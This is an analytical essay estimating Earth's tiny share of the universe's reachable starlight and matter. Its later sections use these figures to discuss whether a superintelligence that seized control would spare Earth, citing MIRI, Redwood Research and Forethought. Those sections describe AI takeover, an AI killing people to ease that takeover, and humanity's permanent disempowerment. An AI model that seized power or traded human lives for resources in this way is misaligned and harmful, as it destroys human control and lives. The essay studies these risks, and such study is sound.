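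Earth receives 4.4×10^-30 of the starlight in the affectable universe. Its 1.8 billion years are 1.8×10^-5 of the 10^14 years that people usually give for the stelliferous era. Multiplying the two shares would give 8×10^-35, or about 10^-34.

Multiplying the stars' present output by 10^14 years gives the right total only if they sustain that output throughout. They would then emit 1.3×10^68 joules, the energy contained in 1.4×10^51 kg of matter. All the stars in the affectable universe have a mass of only 3.2×10^50 kg, so they would have to radiate more than four times their own mass. Fusion can turn only about 0.5% of a star's mass into light, so the multiplication overstates the energy left in today's stars by a factor of about 900. Even if stars that have yet to form tripled the supply, the result would still be too high by a factor of about 300.

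Comparing energy stocks avoids the problem. Today's stars will radiate between 0.1% and 0.5% of their mass, or 3×10^64 to 1.5×10^65 joules. That is 30.5 to 31.2 orders of magnitude more than Earth's 10^34 joules.

The power ratio can still give the right answer if it is multiplied by the right ratio of times. At today's output, 1.5×10^65 joules would last 60 to 120 billion years. Earth's 1.8 billion years are between 1.5% and 3% of that, which adds 1.5 to 1.8 orders of magnitude to the gap in power, for a total of 31.2. Using 10^14 years instead would add 4.7 orders of magnitude to the gap in power, rather than 1.5 to 1.8.

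Published estimates of the endowment tend to err in the other direction, by using short stellar lifetimes. Arbital treats a star's lifetime as 1 billion years, and Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), uses an average of 5 billion years and assumes that no new stars form. Short lifetimes are reasonable for their purpose, which was to calculate lower bounds on how much computing starlight could power, but not for measuring Earth's share. With the stars at 4×10^46 watts, these lifetimes would give gaps of 29.1 and 29.8 orders of magnitude. The choice of lifetime alone can change the answer by five orders of magnitude, although the amount of hydrogen in the stars limits the true range to about one.

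### Counting Earth-like planets

Bostrom's 2013 paper also estimates how many people could live on Earth in the future. If at least a billion people can live here sustainably and the planet stays habitable for at least another billion years, there is room for at least 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, estimate that the stars within reach could support about 10^35 biological human lives. They assume that there are 10^18 to 10^20 such stars and that no other intelligent civilization exists in the observable universe. Their estimate is 19 orders of magnitude larger than the 10^16 lives that Earth could support.

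A passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, leads to the same gap of 19 orders of magnitude. It assumes that a tenth of stars have a planet that people could live on, if necessary after engineering its climate, and that each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, with each person living a century. Bostrom assumes the same population, duration and lifespan for Earth, so these figures cancel and the gap is just the number of habitable planets, 10^20 stars divided by ten. With 10^18 stars, the gap would be 17.

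The share of stars with a habitable planet is the weakest of these assumptions. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom puts it at one in a thousand and estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10^34 years of human life. That is 16 orders of magnitude more than the figure for Earth, three fewer than in the estimate above. Two of those three come from the lower share and the third from a lower number of stars, about 10^19. Bostrom calls these inputs debatable but notes that changing them by a few orders of magnitude would still leave an astronomical total.

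Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024) estimated the number of planets another way in *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, combining a model of how galaxies grow with rules for how planets form. They found about 10^20 Earth-like planets and 10^18 habitable Earths in our past light cone, the part of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. The affectable universe has about 1/22 of the observable universe's volume, so a simple scaling gives it 5×10^18 Earth-like planets and 5×10^16 habitable ones. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the light cone includes distant regions only as they were when young, with fewer planets. Given 3.2×10^20 stars in the affectable universe, that is one Earth-like planet for every 70 stars and one habitable Earth for every 7,000. The gap would be 18.7 orders of magnitude for Earth-like planets and 16.7 for habitable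 ones.

Bostrom's figure of one in ten is therefore generous unless people can make many barren planets habitable. A range of 16 to 19.5 orders of magnitude seems reasonable for the whole affectable universe.

This is at least ten orders of magnitude less than the gap in starlight, mostly because most starlight misses the planets. A planet like Earth catches less than a billionth of its star's light, which accounts for 9.3 orders of magnitude. If one star in ten has an Earth-like planet, the light from the other nine adds another order. The average star is only a third as bright as the Sun, which reduces the difference by half an order.

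The planet count is also low because it assumes that every planet lasts only a billion years. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass shines for about 6 trillion years, so a planet around it could support life for thousands of times as long as Earth if it stayed habitable throughout. It is unclear whether it would. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) list several reasons why others think it might not, including stellar flares and the tendency of such planets to keep one side always facing the star.

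The other assumption is that people live only on natural planets. According to *Superintelligence*, taking apart uninhabitable planets to build new Earths, or packing people more densely, could raise the number of lives by at least a couple of orders of magnitude. Rotating space habitats could add many more. For a civilization able to build habitats freely, the limit would eventually be starlight rather than the number of natural planets. The affectable universe now produces enough starlight to give 2×10^29 planets as much light as Earth receives.

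### An error budget in powers of ten

The formula below shows how the main inputs combine when starlight or matter is the source of energy:

gap = log₁₀(s × M × c² × ε / (P × T))

M is the mass the civilization could use if it reached the whole affectable universe, s is the share of that universe it occupies, and ε is the share of the mass it converts into energy. P is the power of the sunlight reaching Earth, and T is how long Earth stays habitable.

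If the civilization reaches everything (s = 1) and stars radiate 0.25% of their mass, as the Sun will, the stars supply 7×10^64 joules and the gap is 30.9 orders of magnitude. The next table shows how far each source of uncertainty could move the gap from this starting value. A minus sign means a smaller gap and so a larger share for Earth.

| Source of uncertainty | Range | Effect on the gap | Basis |
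|---|---|---|---|
| Mass in stars | 21% either way | −0.1 to +0.1 | measurement |
| Present expansion rate | up to 8% higher | −0.1 to 0 | measurement |
| Number of galaxies | 17.5 to 50 billion | less than 0.1 | measurement |
| Earth's lifespan without maintenance | 1 to 1.87 billion years | 0 to +0.3 | climate models |
| Share of stars' mass radiated | 0.1% to 0.5% | −0.4 to +0.3 | stellar models |
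| Stars yet to form | up to twice the energy left in today's stars | 0 to +0.5 | galaxy models |
| Earth's lifespan with maintenance | 5 billion years | −0.4 | guess about behaviour |
| Travel speed | 10% to 100% of light speed | −3.0 to 0 | guess about technology |
| Starlight lost before arrival | up to half | −0.3 to 0 | follows from travel time |
| Black holes instead of starlight | stars alone, or all ordinary matter | +1.4 to +2.7 | guess about technology |
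| Rival civilizations | 10^5 to 3×10^7 galaxies left for us | −5.3 to −2.8 | guess about aliens |
| Dark energy | collapse in 20 billion years, or an end to the acceleration | −1 to +5 | unsettled physics |

The first six rows are measurements or the results of fairly mature models. If their errors are independent, they should partly cancel. Combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, they come to about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of three. Even if every error widened the gap, the total error would be little more than one order of magnitude.

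The number of galaxies has little effect on the estimate, because the disputed ones are mostly small. Assumptions about technology and rivals matter much more. Cutting the travel speed from light speed to a tenth of it removes 99.9% of the reachable territory, a far larger effect than any plausible error in estimating the mass of the stars. At 2% of light speed, the loss would be 5.1 orders of magnitude, equal to the largest estimated loss to rivals. If spacecraft could not travel between groups of galaxies, the loss would be about 8.5 orders of magnitude. Astronomical observations cannot reduce this uncertainty, because it depends on technology that does not yet exist.

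### Limits that overlap

Adding up every row would count some losses twice. Speed and rivals both limit territory, so only the tighter limit applies. A civilization limited to half of light speed loses 0.9 orders of magnitude, but if rivals left it only 30 million galaxies, its total loss would be 2.8 orders, not the 3.7 given by adding the two.

Late arrival overlaps with both. A civilization that rivals confined to nearby galaxies would arrive early and waste little starlight.

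Estimates of how much territory rivals would leave vary widely. Hanson and colleagues estimate 10^5 to 3×10^7 galaxies for each expanding civilization, while *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) suggests that one could control "perhaps thousands of superclusters". If a supercluster is a sphere with a radius of 300 million light years, which Ord says is about the size of our own, Laniakea, it holds about 100,000 galaxies, and the affectable universe has room for about 170,000 superclusters of this size. Hanson and colleagues' range is then about 1 to 300 superclusters. A territory of several thousand would reduce the gap between Earth and the whole by only one or two orders of magnitude.

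Speed also affects how crowded the universe becomes. The volume each civilization could fill grows with the cube of its speed. Doubling everyone's speed therefore multiplies the exponent in the formula for empty space by eight, so the empty share shrinks very quickly. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) uses the self-indication assumption to conclude that life will fill most of the universe if it can expand at a moderate to high fraction of light speed. This conclusion holds whether we now see no expanding civilizations or a hundred.

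If that is right, fast spacecraft would not give Earth's descendants a much larger territory, because other civilizations would have them too. The largest estimates of the endowment therefore require both fast travel and an empty universe. The self-indication assumption is disputed, and humanity may well be alone, but it would be a mistake to treat travel speed and the presence of rivals as unrelated.

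### Low, central and high cases

The following cases apply these rules. The first two describe a civilization that stops expanding early.

| Case | Energy available outside Earth | Earth's sunlight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system only | 6×10^43 to 4×10^44 J | 10^34 J | 10 to 11 |
| Milky Way only | 2×10^55 to 10^56 J | 10^34 J | 21 to 22 |
| Low | 1.6×10^59 J | 2.7×10^34 J | 25 |
| Central | 9×10^63 J | 10^34 J | 30 |
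| High | 4×10^66 J | 5.5×10^33 J | 33 |

For the solar system, the lower figure includes the Sun's light only until its steady phase ends, and the higher figure also includes its light as a red giant.

In the low case, rivals leave Earth's descendants 100,000 galaxies, whose stars radiate only 0.1% of their mass. This case also assumes that people on Earth use a sunshade to keep the planet habitable for five billion years. A civilization without rivals would reach about the same number of galaxies if it could travel at only 2% of light speed.

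The central case assumes expansion at a sustained half of light speed, no rivals, constant dark energy and stars that radiate 0.25% of their mass. It leaves out stars that have yet to form, which would add to the total, and light lost before the civilization arrives, which would subtract from it. Each could change the result by up to a third or half of an order of magnitude.

The high case assumes that the civilization travels at close to light speed through a universe with no other civilizations, and drops stars and the gas around galaxies into black holes. It also assumes that Earth stays habitable for only a billion years. Including the gas between galaxies would raise the gap to nearly 34 orders of magnitude. An end to cosmic acceleration could add another five by the time the last stars go out, if no rivals took the extra galaxies.

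The low and high cases each combine several unlikely assumptions, so the true figure probably lies well between them if expansion beyond the galaxy happens. Nobody has good grounds for assigning a probability to such expansion. If a civilization never leaves the solar system, the gap between Earth and the whole is about 20 orders of magnitude smaller than in the central case. That difference is larger than the combined effect of every other uncertainty in the budget.

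Averaging over the cases can also mislead. Suppose there is an even chance that expansion stops at the solar system and an even chance that the central case comes true. The average energy available outside Earth is then half the central figure, or 29.7 orders of magnitude more than Earth's sunlight. Averaging Earth's share instead gives about 10^-11, because Earth has about 2.5×10^-11 of the Sun's remaining light in the solar-system case, and the central case adds almost nothing to the average. Both calculations are correct, but their results differ by almost 19 orders of magnitude, so an "expected" share for Earth means little unless its author explains which quantity was averaged.

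## What the fraction shows about sparing Earth and about confining humanity to it

People use Earth's tiny share of resources to argue that a superintelligence that takes control of the world would give up almost nothing by sparing Earth, and that a humanity left with only Earth would have lost almost everything. Both claims can be true, since the AI would give up only the sunlight that people kept. But we can't infer from the first claim whether humanity would survive without assuming something about the AI's goals, and the second claim depends on what makes a future valuable.

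### The price and the motive

In the essay that MIRI published in 2024, Yudkowsky compares an AI that does not care about people to the billionaire Bernard Arnault. Earth receives 4.5×10^-10 of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18. Arnault could easily spare that much, but being rich gives him no reason to send it to a stranger. Yudkowsky argues that the AI would likewise close any gap in its Dyson swarm that let sunlight reach Earth, because it would do slightly better with the extra light.

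Yudkowsky also doubts that people could buy the sunlight. By the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this assumes that both countries go on existing. An AI would let people keep the sunlight in exchange for their work only if that work was worth more to it than what it could make with the same light.

The argument is aimed only at the claim that the solar system's size would protect Earth. Yudkowsky points out that an AI that wanted people to live wouldn't need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. (Growing their food would take considerably more.)

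Readers who replied to the MIRI essay questioned the analogy. One estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77.18. But he chose the causes himself, and his fortune would cover only 2.2 billion gifts of that size. Another reader objected that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, not asking for a gift. That distinction matters only to an AI that respects existing claims. A third reader asked why an advanced AI would favour humans over others with a claim on it, such as the earlier AI models that led to it.

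One of these readers also complained that Yudkowsky had not engaged with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who argues that a superintelligence might care about people a little. Slight concern is enough if sparing people takes a small enough share of its resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* develops the same reply. It estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and that keeping people only as digital copies of their minds might take a trillionth. A billionth of the world's annual economic output is a little over $100,000, and people spend far more than that protecting wild animals.

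Redwood Research thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI that had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would pay it to. A reader of the essay put the chance that it would care even slightly at 10% to 15% at most. Both estimates are guesses about minds that don't yet exist, and knowing Earth's share of the sunlight doesn't help us choose between them.

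Sparing Earth would use only a small fraction of the resources an AI could reach, but that doesn't protect people if the AI has another reason to kill them. Redwood Research expects about half of all people to die if an AI takes over, partly because killing many of them might make the takeover easier.

### The size of the gap

Sunlight is only part of the price, and even that part is more complicated than a single fraction suggests. Earth moves, so a gap in the swarm would have to follow it around the Sun. The alternative is to keep collectors out of Earth's orbital path altogether by leaving an empty band around the swarm. Seen from the Sun, Earth has an angular width of 2R/d, where R is its radius and d is its distance. A band of that width covers this share of the sphere:

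R/d = 4.3×10^-5

This is about 94,000 times the share covered by a moving gap.

Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is 109 times as wide as Earth. If the swarm were at Mercury's distance, a gap covering 4.5×10^-10 of it would expose only a speck of the Sun's disc to Earth, which would get about a thirty-thousandth of its usual sunlight. To keep the whole disc in view, the gap would have to be about 860,000 km across, or 1.4×10^-5 of the sphere. A permanent open band would have to cover about 0.7% of the sphere.

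Most of the light passing through such a gap or band would miss Earth, and the builder could catch it with more collectors farther out. The fraction of energy lost would then fall back towards 4.5×10^-10. Yudkowsky's figure is therefore a good estimate of the light an AI would have to give up, but it understates the size of the gap or band the AI would have to leave open.

A moving gap would need constant upkeep. A collector orbiting at Mercury's distance in the same plane as Earth would pass between Earth and the Sun every 116 days and have to turn edge-on for up to six and a half hours each time. Failed collectors would drift through the gap and block some of the light unless something removed them.

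### Waste heat and rock

*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* explains that a swarm must eventually radiate all the energy it consumes as waste heat. If a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would be dark but would not freeze, because it would still receive about as much energy as it does now, in the form of infrared.

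Opening a gap for sunlight would then overheat Earth. The planet would receive its normal sunlight plus roughly the same amount of infrared, and it would have to be about 60°C hotter to radiate all that away, not counting further effects on the climate. The builder would have to point its radiators elsewhere or put a filter in front of Earth that let light through and reflected infrared. Neither would use much of the swarm's power, since the heat is waste anyway, but people would depend on the equipment for as long as the swarm existed.

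Putting the swarm outside Earth's orbit would remove the need for a gap and provide more surface for radiating heat. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) calculates that factories running at 255 kelvin (-18°C) would need the surface of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit to radiate away the Sun's whole output. But a swarm outside the orbit would send heat inwards too. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) studied swarms of solar cells, which have to stay cool to work well. He found that life on Earth could survive only if the swarm extended beyond Earth's orbit, and that people would need to control the planet's temperature even then.

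Peters also describes a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would supply 4% of the Sun's power as electricity and warm Earth by less than 3°C. Peters sized the swarm by the silicon available in the solar system, so the other 96% should not be counted as power given up to save Earth.

Industry on Earth itself would be harder to reconcile with human life. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) finds that continued exponential growth in energy use would make a planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. At 1% growth a year, humanity's energy use would equal all the sunlight that Earth absorbs in about 880 years. If an AI's industry started from today's energy use and doubled every year, it would reach that level in 13 years. An AI that wanted to keep Earth habitable would have to limit its industry here early on, while nearly all its factories were still on Earth.

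Sparing Earth would also mean leaving its rock unused. Earth has half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, so this could be a significant sacrifice for a builder that needed a lot of solid material quickly. A swarm of thin collectors, though, might need only half of Mercury's mass. On the largest scale the loss is again tiny, because Earth's mass is about 2×10^-26 of the mass of the stars in the affectable universe.

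### What a delay costs

Limiting industry on Earth to keep people alive would slow an AI's expansion. Redwood Research thinks this delay is probably the main disadvantage to the AI of sparing them, and estimates it at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year.

The affectable universe loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, according to Ord. Earth receives 4.4×10^-30 of the starlight in that region. The delay that would cost an AI the same share is:

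4.4×10^-30 × 5×10^9 years = 2.2×10^-20 years

Giving up the sunlight that reaches Earth would be equivalent to delaying expansion by about 0.7 trillionths of a second. Giving up Earth's matter as well would raise that to about 3 billionths of a second. A one-month delay would lose 1.7×10^-11 of the reachable volume, nearly 4 billion billion times as much as giving up the sunlight.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the affectable universe | Equivalent delay |
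|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 4.4×10^-30 of the starlight | 0.7 trillionths of a second |
| Earth's matter | 2×10^-26 of the mass in stars | 3 billionths of a second |
| One month of expansion | 1.7×10^-11 of the volume | one month |
| One year of expansion | 2×10^-10 of the volume | one year |

Sparing Earth would probably reduce the resources an AI could reach by about one part in 10^11, which is below Redwood Research's limit of a billionth. The estimate of one part in 10^30 leaves out almost all of this loss. A delay of five years would reduce those resources by a billionth, and a delay of a little under two days by a trillionth.

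By contrast, an AI that never leaves the solar system would lose more by leaving Earth its sunlight than by delaying a month. The Sun has about five billion years of steady burning left, and the sunlight that reaches Earth over that time equals 2.3 years of the Sun's total output.

Competition could make sparing Earth a much larger sacrifice. If two rival AIs both ran industries that doubled every month, one that paused for a month to protect Earth would end up half the size of the other. The pause would forfeit only a tiny share of the universe, but it might let the rival win. Redwood Research lists such a race among the cases in which slight concern for people would not be enough to protect them. Another is an AI so impatient that it would count a month's delay as a large loss. An AI might also never get around to such a minor goal.

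### A small share of a very large total

A reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objects that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy. By Ord's count, it would be about 20 galaxies, and even a month's delay would forfeit about 5 billion stars. An AI that would give up one extra star to save Earth, but not a billion, would not wait a month to save it.

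The essay replies that some agents will spend a small fraction of what they have on a cause however rich they become, while others weigh the cause against whatever else the same resources could buy, so a large enough prize outweighs it. It says AIs may well care in the first way, and adds that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Critics in the same discussion think this first kind of concern is a human quirk that a superintelligence is unlikely to share.

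Whether the size of the universe helps humanity depends on which kind of concern an AI has. A larger endowment makes Earth's sunlight a smaller share of the total, but a year's delay still loses about one part in 5 billion, which amounts to more stars put out of reach. A bigger universe therefore gives an AI that compares Earth with those stars a stronger reason not to wait.

### Surviving without control of the rest

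Some writers on AI call the second claim's outcome *permanent disempowerment*. People survive, and may live very well, but never regain control of more than a tiny part of the universe. On this view, a superintelligence would lack matter and energy, not goods or know-how, so if it kept people at all, it could give them the best life their allotment allowed. But they could never grow into minds as powerful as the AI's. In the very long run, when energy became scarce, the small allotment would also limit how long they could live and how many could exist.

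Supporters of this view use it to argue for postponing superintelligence, perhaps for as long as 1,000 years, until people can build it without losing control. Such a delay would put about two parts in 10 million of the affectable universe out of reach, whereas confining humanity to Earth would give up nearly all of it. This comparison does not cover whether the delay would succeed or how it would affect people alive now, who might miss out on medical advances.

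Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) counts some futures as existential catastrophes even though humans survive in them. Its example is a misaligned superintelligence that takes power from people and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves humans the way people have conserved giant pandas.

That example depends on everything else having low value. Forethought also considers futures in which different groups divide up space, and argues that such a future could achieve anything from almost none to all of the possible value, depending on how much each group controls and what it does with it. If humanity lost control of the cosmic endowment to an AI whose civilization was valuable in itself, the endowment would not be wasted.

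### From resources to value

Earth's share of resources is also its share of value only if value grows in proportion to resources. If it does, and Earth has one part in 10^30 of the total, then a future confined to Earth has one part in 10^30 of the possible value. A one in 10^29 chance of getting everything, with extinction otherwise, would then be better than the certainty of keeping Earth.

Many people would reject that gamble, and one way to justify doing so is to suppose that value has an upper limit. Forethought describes a theory of this kind:

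V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Here each v is one person's wellbeing, and f is a function, such as tanh, that always rises but never passes a maximum. Suppose that everyone is equally happy and that the value of a future with n people alive at a time is tanh(n / 50 billion), where 1 is the maximum. A population of 100 billion would then achieve 96% of all possible value, and spreading to every star within reach could add at most the remaining 4%.

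Forethought's "common-sense utopia" has 100 billion people at a time, all wonderfully happy. The sunlight reaching Earth would provide each of them with 1.7 million watts, so energy need not prevent that many people from living on Earth. But people in this utopia would also be free to live elsewhere, which they couldn't do if humanity were confined to Earth.

The choice of 50 billion is arbitrary, and with 10 billion people the same formula gives only 20% of the maximum. A humanity confined to Earth might therefore lose 4% of the possible value, 80% of it or nearly all of it, though its share of the starlight is the same in each case.

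Forethought does not find such theories convincing. If value has a single limit for the whole universe, the worth of what people do today depends on how well ancient societies lived and whether happy aliens exist. And if a great deal of value already exists elsewhere, anything humanity adds is a small change to a large total. The curve relating value to resources is almost straight over a small enough range, so value would again be nearly proportional to resources.

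Suffering may also be able to make a future worse without limit, even if there is a limit to how good a future can be. Forethought argues that making a terrible future ten times bigger plausibly makes it ten times worse, however bad it already was. Someone who agreed might think that Earth was nearly enough for humanity and still care greatly about what an AI did with the other 3×10^20 stars.
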